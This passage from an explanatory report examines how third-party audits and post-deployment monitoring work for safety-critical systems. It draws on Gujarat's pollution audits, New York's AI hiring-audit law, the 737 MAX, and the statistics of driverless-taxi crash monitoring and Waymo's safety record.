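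The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limits. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over 10 times the limit.

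Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Higher fees alone would not stop a plant from bribing the auditor, and repeat checks alone would do little if auditors still attracted clients through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of the audit.

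Two of the parts have some separate evidence behind them. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, which suggests that auditors became more honest. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at such plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused either change.

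The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

Credit rating agencies can face a similar conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

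### New York City's hiring audits

A second team could repeat the measurements that Gujarat's auditors took. Auditing software is harder, and New York City has one of the longest records of trying to make companies do it. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

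The auditor calculates what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and generally treat anything lower as evidence of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

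Employers also decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely entirely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters consider the tool's score alongside other criteria can conclude that no audit is needed. This exemption relies on the kind of human oversight that Green found people cannot reliably provide.

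Few audits have appeared. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers found 14 audit reports among one group of 267 employers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies after hundreds of hours of searching. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, and such software often includes automated screening. The missing audits don't prove that the other companies are breaking the law, since many may have decided that it doesn't apply to them.

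The audits that employers do publish mostly look good. *Null Compliance* examined 13 different reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers may also be hiding bad results. Consumer Reports explains that a published audit showing discrimination could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if it finds out about the violation.

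Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the 116 audits they had found were inadequate as tests of bias. Some used test data in questionable ways, or combined data so that readers could not see the underlying figures. Others used measures that did not match how employers use the tools. Many applicants also do not state their sex or race, and the results can depend heavily on which groups they belong to. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex and the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the tool advanced 40 of 140 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.57. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that many tools that had appeared to pass could fail.

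Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law left room for dishonest employers to cherry-pick, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. Publication was of limited use because the city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's record.

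In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on the law. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

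The Comptroller's review worked like the repeat checks in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator. In both places, a second review of the same material found many problems that the first reviewers had missed or concealed. None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer.

### A certified dam and a self-certified aircraft

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing about 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable in 2018. Brazilian prosecutors say TÜV SÜD's engineers issued the certificate even though they had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against the kind of failure that later occurred, below the minimum of 1.3 that specialists had recommended. The prosecutors also say Vale had replaced an earlier consultant who would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal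 responsibility.

If the prosecutors are right, the auditor had the competence and access to find the problem, and did find it. On their account, the audit failed because the criteria let the engineers accept a lower figure, and because the engineers depended on a client who could go elsewhere. This is close to what happened in Gujarat, where auditors also knew how to get the right answer. A different part of TÜV SÜD did the work for Waymo and Motional, so the Brazilian case is little evidence of that work's quality. But Waymo and Motional also chose their auditor, which is the arrangement that seems to have gone wrong in Brazil.

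The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had long let selected Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf, so no outside auditor checked much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on.

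Random assignment of auditors would not have solved this problem, because the FAA had delegated the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. They had better access and probably more expertise than any outsider, but they were not independent, and the FAA lacked the information to notice what they had missed. Delegation does not always fail, since regulators have relied on it for decades while airliners became extremely safe. It seems most dangerous when a design changes late and the people who know about the change answer to a company in a hurry to sell it.

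### Which features have evidence behind them

| Feature | Evidence that it makes audits work |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, with pay for accuracy added later | A randomised trial found far fewer false reports and less pollution |
| Pay for accuracy or repeat checks alone | Suggestive comparisons within that trial |
| Serious penalties for failing | The plants with the most to fear cut pollution most, though nobody varied the penalties at random |
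| Qualifications, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence | Gujarat already had all three, and false reports were still common |
| Publication of results | In New York, few audits appeared, and employers may have withheld the bad ones |
| Deeper access, larger samples, assurance levels and findings that lapse | Sensible, but nobody has tested whether they lead auditors to find more faults |

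The fourth row is a problem for current proposals, because accreditation and waiting periods are easier to introduce than a new way of paying auditors. Both may still be useful as part of a larger reform, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that they will not lead to honest reports on their own while companies choose and pay their auditors.

It is uncertain how well the Gujarat reform would work for autonomous systems. A second engineer can retest a factory's waste water within days and compare the two readings. But if a second reviewer of Aurora's safety case disagreed with Edge Case about whether a simulation is realistic, no laboratory test could settle the question. Repeat checks would work best on audit questions that have definite answers, such as whether a test took place, whether the logs match the reported result and whether the taxis stop for a child-sized dummy in the rain.

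Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Dozens of firms audited the plants in Gujarat, but only a few organisations have the expertise to review a frontier AI model or a driverless truck. An auditor might need months to understand one company's system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields a regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time. Central payment is easier to copy, because a regulator could charge every developer a fee and hire the auditors itself, even if it had only three to choose from.

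## How does monitoring after deployment work?

Auditors and test engineers examine a system before it has done most of its driving, and the worst failures are too rare for them to count in advance. Monitoring after deployment has to supply the evidence that testing cannot, and testing reaches that limit early for driverless taxis.

### How many miles testing takes

Suppose the taxis have injury crashes at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that they drive *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). The company wants a clean record so long that taxis at the limit of acceptable risk would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

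*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, though it does not mean a 95% chance that the taxis are safe. For a limit of 2 injury crashes per million miles, the company needs about 1.5 million miles. If each of its 100 taxis drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 15,000 miles a day and reaches 1.5 million miles in 100 days.

Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) use the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match this rate. The taxi fleet would need 50 years to drive that far.

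These are minimum figures, because they assume no injury crashes. Taxis with a true rate of 1 injury crash per million miles, half the limit, have only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million miles without one. After one crash, the company needs about 2.4 million miles in total for the same confidence, and after two it needs about 3.1 million.

It takes far longer to show that the taxis are better than human drivers. The mileages below are Kalra and Paddock's, converted into time for a fleet that covers 15,000 miles a day:

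| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million miles (50 years) | 3.9 million (260 days) | 1.6 million (107 days) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of proving it | 11 billion miles (2,000 years) | 161 million (29 years) | 65 million (12 years) |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the rates for human drivers as known and fixed. Drivers and police leave many injuries and crashes unreported, and American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

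The calculations also assume that the taxis and the streets stay the same. If the company updates its software every month, no version completes 100 days of driving. And if a tenth of the miles are in rain, the fleet needs 1,000 days to show that it meets the limit in rain.

### What earlier evidence can add

The company already has evidence from simulations, closed-course tests and a safety case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with road miles using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the taxis meet a target stricter than the limit. Of all the more detailed sets of beliefs compatible with that statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the company.

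If there are no crashes, the least favourable possibility is that the taxis either just meet the target or just miss the limit. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence in the target, *ε* the target rate and *p* the limit. After *n* miles without a crash, confidence that the taxis are within the limit is at least

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

Suppose the target is 1 injury crash per million miles and the limit is 2. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the target will be 95% confident that it is within the limit after 50 days. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 343 days, over three times as long as the simple calculation gives.

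Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for deaths. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles. Even 69 million miles would take the taxi fleet more than 12 years to drive.

A single death also eliminates this reduction in required miles, because it is strong evidence against the assessor's initial belief. After one death, the assessor with 90% initial confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with about 1.2 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

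The argument therefore depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the record of similar systems, and backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. These sources are sensible, but turning them into a percentage still takes judgement. Strigini, a co-author, concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

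Earlier miles are also weaker evidence after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, Zhao and colleagues require no further miles. At 99% certainty they require about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city's because the assessor had strong evidence there that the car met a strict target, but has only a doubtful comparison for the second city. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

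Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a milder case, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. They keep the software fixed and leave software updates for later work.

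Most of these calculations treat each mile as an independent test. But a taxi that misreads a new junction may misread it every time it passes, so a thousand miles around the same few blocks reveal less than a thousand miles across the city. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for doubt about whether tests are independent in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, and find that consecutive failures raise the mileage needed more than the same number of failures spread out.

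If the earlier evidence is good, a small fleet can support a claim about injury crashes within months, but not one about deaths. The company has to start the service with some uncertainty unresolved and watch what happens. Monitors in the taxi can react within a fraction of a second. Staff who study the fleet's data can react within days or months, and a regulator usually takes longer.

### Monitors and backup controllers

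Many runtime monitors follow a design called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while they run. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. A simpler safe controller is kept as a backup, and a monitor switches control between the two.

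The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a safe region, which contains all states that exclude outcomes such as a collision, and a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch before the taxi leaves the recovery region, because once the taxi is about to leave the safe region, it is too late to keep it safe.

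For a taxi approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 mph on a dry road, the recovery region ends 14.5 metres from the obstacle, if the backup reacts in half a second and brakes as hard as the taxis did in tests. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the taxi can travel 1.1 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at least 15.6 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road, it has to switch earlier. The switching rule depends on the vehicle and its conditions, so engineers have to design a new one for each use.

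*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought about how much must be proved beforehand. One verifies the backup, the monitor and the switch so that nobody has to verify the complex controller. The other makes no assumptions about the backup. The system keeps computing safe trajectories as it runs and can return to the latest one at any time.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. They prove that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The value of such a proof depends on how accurate the predictions behind the checks are, and it's much easier to predict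 the path of an aircraft that the system controls than that of a child behind a van.

A monitor is also of little use if it makes the same mistake as the controller. If both rely on a camera that misses a child, neither will brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in components that learn from data. Using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off before the crash in Tempe, could have acted as a separate check.

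Bloomfield and colleagues' safety case template for monitors includes three "guards", which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In a taxi, these might detect snow, a failed sensor and a command to drive at 25 mph past a parked van. The template also covers recovery actions. The taxi might finish its trip slowly in snow but pull over at once if a sensor fails.

A monitor can intervene when there is no danger or fail to intervene when there is, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a fleet of 100 taxis drives ten hours a day, and each taxi's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks. The fleet then makes 36 million checks and 36 unnecessary emergency stops a day, any of which could injure a passenger or cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss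 more real dangers.

It is also hard to tell from the records how often a monitor is right. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain why in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the monitor lets the taxi continue, the recording usually shows whether that was safe. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a crash or braked for no reason. Analysts then have to model what would have happened without the braking, including how other people would have reacted, and the answer depends on the model they use.

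Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even with conservative Bayesian inference, if a company's records of monitor failures don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. The method guarantees caution only with respect to the evidence used, and the records may omit important details. The type of failure is therefore worth recording from the first day, since analysts may not be able to recover it later.

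### Deriving what to measure from the safety case

A fleet of 100 taxis produces far more data than anyone can study, so engineers have to choose what to monitor. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) base that choice on the safety case rather than on whatever the vehicles already record, which companies are tempted to use. Before deployment, engineers go through each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case and ask what could happen in service to invalidate it. For each answer, they decide what to monitor, how to judge the result and what value should trigger a response.

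Applied to the taxi company's safety case, the method might produce this list. The last three measures and triggers come from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's own example:

| Part of the safety case | What could defeat it in service | What staff monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People step out close to a taxi at most 5 times per million miles | Pedestrians behave differently around an empty driver's seat | Step-outs in the fleet's recordings | More than 5 per million miles |
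| Taxis slow to 15 mph beside vehicles that could hide a person | The software overlooks some parked vehicles | Speed beside parked vehicles | More than 1 in 1,000 passes above 15 mph |
| The software detects pedestrians as well as it did in tests | The streets differ from the test conditions | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The cameras are correctly aligned | They drift out of position | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
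| The test results apply to the software in use | Someone installs a different version | Version number | Any version that the company has not approved |

Each of these is a safety performance indicator for a particular claim. Total miles driven would not qualify, because no value of it would show that a claim was false. Some of the triggers don't require data from the road. For example, replacing a camera with a newer model may invalidate tests that engineers ran with the old one, so a report of the change can count as evidence against the safety case.

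The indicator for missed pedestrians is hard to use because a taxi cannot log a person it never detected. Staff can search earlier footage for people the software noticed late, or review a random sample of video by hand, but neither method will find everyone.

The length of the monitoring period matters as much as the percentage threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software missed 5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests. If staff checked the count after every 1,000 miles, it would be more than 10% above the test rate about 38% of the time by chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10% rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need a period long enough to expect about 640 misses at the test rate, which would take this fleet eight or nine days.

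When an indicator crosses its threshold, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want the company to assess every part of the safety case that depends on it. The cause may be a change on the streets, a weak component or a badly chosen threshold, and the problem may affect the whole fleet or only one district. The company then has to rebut the evidence or act on it. It might argue that a second sensor makes up for the missed pedestrians, and record this reasoning in the safety case. If it can't rebut the evidence, it has to restrict the service or take the fleet off the road.

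Rebuttals must be allowed because some alarms will be false, but they are also the easiest part of the method to abuse. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept a lack of significant incidents as a possible reason to think the risk is still tolerable. People assumed much the same about the Nimrod. A small fleet would often go months without a serious incident even if its risk had doubled. A rebuttal is more convincing if it relies on new evidence about the particular claim, such as tests of the second sensor alone.

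Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate their method with a simplified example and leave testing its effectiveness to future work. The method makes gaps in monitoring easier to see because a reviewer can look for claims without an indicator. But it can miss events that nobody anticipated when choosing the indicators. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also include general incident reports, which may reveal such events.

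### Revising the case

Suppose the taxis have driven 2.7 million miles in 180 days of service. The company claimed there would be no more than 5 step-outs per million miles, but it has counted 24, or about 9 per million. If the true rate were 5 per million, a count of 24 or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

No taxi has injured anyone who stepped out, but the company can no longer show that such injuries will stay within the 0.1 injury crashes per million miles it had allowed. With an injury in at most 1 of 50 step-outs, it now has to expect up to 0.18 per million miles. To stay within the allowance, it would have to show that the taxis injure at most 1 in 90 of the people who step out, and its tests do not support that.

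Staff then examine the recordings and find that 18 of the 24 step-outs happened near two schools, where children had begun daring each other to make the taxis stop. The company had assumed that people would behave the same way when the driver's seat was empty, but on these streets they did not. It withdraws the taxis from the streets around both schools at the start and end of the school day. The other 6 step-outs occurred over 2.6 million miles, a rate of 2.3 per million miles, and the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 per million.

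This last figure makes the company look slightly better than it should, because the company chose which streets to exclude after seeing where the step-outs happened. The next few months will provide a fairer test. Meanwhile, the company writes the restriction into the top claim of its safety case, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend, so that nobody sends the taxis back to the schools without reconsidering the decision.

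If the company changes the software instead, it has more to show. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their template for system changes, require it to show that the change is adequate, that staff have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes can be trusted. The company may also have to restart some of the counts from road driving with each new version.

Some researchers want to automate part of this work. Diemert's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, presents a method in which assessors rate their belief in a claim in words, such as "very high". They can make a rating depend on an indicator, so that when the count of step-outs crosses its threshold, the method recalculates belief in every claim that relies on that count. This could stop a company from overlooking a warning in a safety case with thousands of parts. Diemert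 evaluated the method through technical analyses and a case study, which don't show whether a drop in belief would give useful warning of accidents.

### Why crash counts react slowly

Injury crashes are the most direct measure of the taxi company's main claim, but a fleet of 100 cars has too few of them to reveal a change quickly. Suppose a software update doubles the true rate from 2 to 4 per million miles. In the next 30 days the fleet drives 450,000 miles, so the expected number of injury crashes rises from 0.9 to 1.8. The company might sound an alarm at two, three or four crashes:

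| Alarm at | Chance of catching the doubled rate | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 crashes | 54% | 23% |
| 3 crashes | 27% | 6% |
| 4 crashes | 11% | 1% |

An alarm set at three crashes misses the change almost three times out of four. If the company uses the same rule every month, it also has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. The counts are too small for any threshold to both catch the change reliably and avoid frequent false alarms.

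The company would have to count crashes for more than nine months to have an 80% chance of catching the change, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then, it would expect about 17 injury crashes at the doubled rate instead of 8 or 9, and it would probably have replaced the software several times. An operator with 3,000 taxis driving the same distance per car could detect the change in about ten days. Crash counts can therefore reveal a change quickly for a large operator but too slowly for a new one, whose software has the shortest record.

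The company doesn't need to wait for a statistical alarm before it reacts to a crash. Engineers can investigate a single crash and find a fault that affects every taxi, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. But they can only do this after a crash, when someone may already have been hurt.

### Near misses and other early signs

Companies therefore look for events that are more common than injuries and happen before them. Suppose a near miss means passing within half a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 mph, and the taxis have 100 near misses for every injury crash. The fleet would have about 9 near misses every three days. If an update doubled that to 18, an alarm set to go off at 15 near misses in three days would have a 79% chance of detecting the change within that time. There would also be a false alarm about once every ten weeks, which is tolerable if staff can check the recordings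 in an afternoon.

Safety engineers call such measures leading indicators. Other candidates are hard braking, breaches of the speed rule and late detection of pedestrians. These measures are useful only if they rise when the danger rises, and it is easy to choose ones that don't. If an update makes the software worse at noticing pedestrians, the taxis will brake hard for fewer of them, so the fleet will look safer even though it has become more dangerous.

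Before relying on near misses as a leading indicator, the company should show that software versions, streets or periods with more near misses also have more injuries afterwards. It should then check that this still holds after an update, since new software may change how often the taxis have near misses without changing the risk of injury in the same proportion. It also needs a way to find near misses that does not rely entirely on the software being examined, such as a separate sensor or a human review of random recordings. The definition of a near miss also has to stay the same, because staff whose bonuses depend on a low count may start recording half-metre gaps as 60 centimetres to avoid counting them.

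The first check is the most difficult because it compares near misses with injuries, and the company started counting near misses because it had too few injuries. One small fleet may need years to establish how the two are related. Several companies could do it sooner by pooling their records, but only if they define a near miss the same way and their vehicles behave similarly. Until then, the company has good reason to investigate a rise in near misses, but a fall is weak evidence that the taxis have become safer.

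During testing, companies commonly count disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues accept that forecasts of the trend are useful for planning but reject them as a basis for safety claims. A falling count may mean that the software has improved, or that drivers have become complacent and take over less often than they should, as the operator who was looking at her phone before the crash in Tempe would have done.

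### What a regulator can see

A regulator that collects reports from every company can notice problems that none of them could detect alone. Suppose ten companies each run 100 taxis, and a new version of a sensor they all buy doubles the rate of injury crashes. Each company would expect 1.8 crashes in 30 days instead of 0.9, and most would see nothing unusual. The regulator would expect 18 instead of 9, and an alarm set at 15 crashes would catch the problem 79% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

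Monitoring works only if the reports are comparable. The regulator needs the number of miles as well as the number of crashes, since four crashes is a worse record for a fleet that has driven fewer miles. It also needs the software version, the driving conditions and a fixed definition of what to report. A common definition would also answer May Mobility's objection that companies' figures on remote help are not comparable.

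Someone also has to be responsible for collecting the data. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that for road vehicles this may involve fleet owners, manufacturers, independent garages and private owners, in countries with different rules. A taxi company that owns and services its fleet has a simpler task than a manufacturer that sells driverless cars to the public.

Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and revised safety requirements. Under such rules, the taxi company might begin with 20 cars in daylight, then earn permission for night driving and later for a larger fleet as its record grew. Starting small limits how many people an unexpected fault can hurt, but a small fleet gathers evidence slowly, so the regulator would at first have to rely more on near misses and the safety case.

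Reports from companies have the same weakness as audits that companies pay for, since a company that reports too many crashes may lose its permit. As with the repeat checks in Gujarat, a regulator could select a few hundred hours of the fleet's recordings at random, have independent reviewers count the near misses, and compare their count with the company's for the same hours.

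## What has monitoring of driverless vehicles and medical AI caught and missed?

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Officials use the reports to look for defects, and researchers use them to compare driverless cars with human drivers. But a car can do something dangerous without crashing, and some serious failures were discovered in other ways.

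### How crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current rule, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. The company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control to a person just before impact. It must also report crashes in which its car touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by swerving so that another car hit a wall.

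The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For less serious crashes, it has until the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

These rules took effect in June 2025 and are looser than the old ones. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. They also had to report even slight physical contact. Now they can leave out crashes that caused $1,000 or less in damage, unless their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

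The new threshold removes a lot of clutter, but it may also remove a warning sign. If a software update made a fleet brake too abruptly, other drivers would bump into the cars more often, and most of the light bumps would no longer be reported. NHTSA could still learn about the problem from more serious crashes or complaints.

The reports have other gaps. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. They may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash, all of which someone checking a safety case would want. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

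### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can properly compare with that of human drivers, because it publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made this comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. The study is independent of Waymo, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

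The researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that took place off public roads, were not crashes or happened under manual control left 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

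Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas over the same years, excluding freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
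| Side or angled collision | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Waymo car runs into the back of another | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of a Waymo car | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists come from four crashes and are very weak evidence. Crash reductions ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

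Waymo's own data cover more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison, found 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and reports an 82% reduction. It counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65.

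Waymo and the IIHS researchers agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes, but they start from very different human crash rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars, all cities | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Waymo cars, San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Part of the gap comes from how each study handles unreported human crashes. Teoh and colleagues left out minor Waymo crashes, while Waymo kept every crash with a reported injury and assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police. That assumption raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5, far too little to explain the fivefold gap in San Francisco. Most of the rest probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to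 the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, since a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But it makes the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depend heavily on a model. Both estimates still show a large advantage, with injury crashes there about 76% lower by the IIHS figures and 90% lower by Waymo's.

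### Objections to the comparison

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Teoh and colleagues required at least two of the three researchers to agree and counted every "maybe" against Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of the maybes and 16% of those marked "no", so their judgements were at least roughly consistent with what people did.

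Another objection is that about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers Waymo's injury rate. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% too. The second point is a good one, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

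The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends the comparison by saying that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparison is fair for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo cars would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that the cars are as good as a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

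The comparison also combines many software versions, so the average could be good even if a recent update was bad. It covers only ordinary streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so we can learn little from its record about freeways, where its cars had some of their worst problems in 2026.

### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish deaths separately. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million needed to show that its death rate matches the national one, but 275 million is enough only if nobody dies over that distance.

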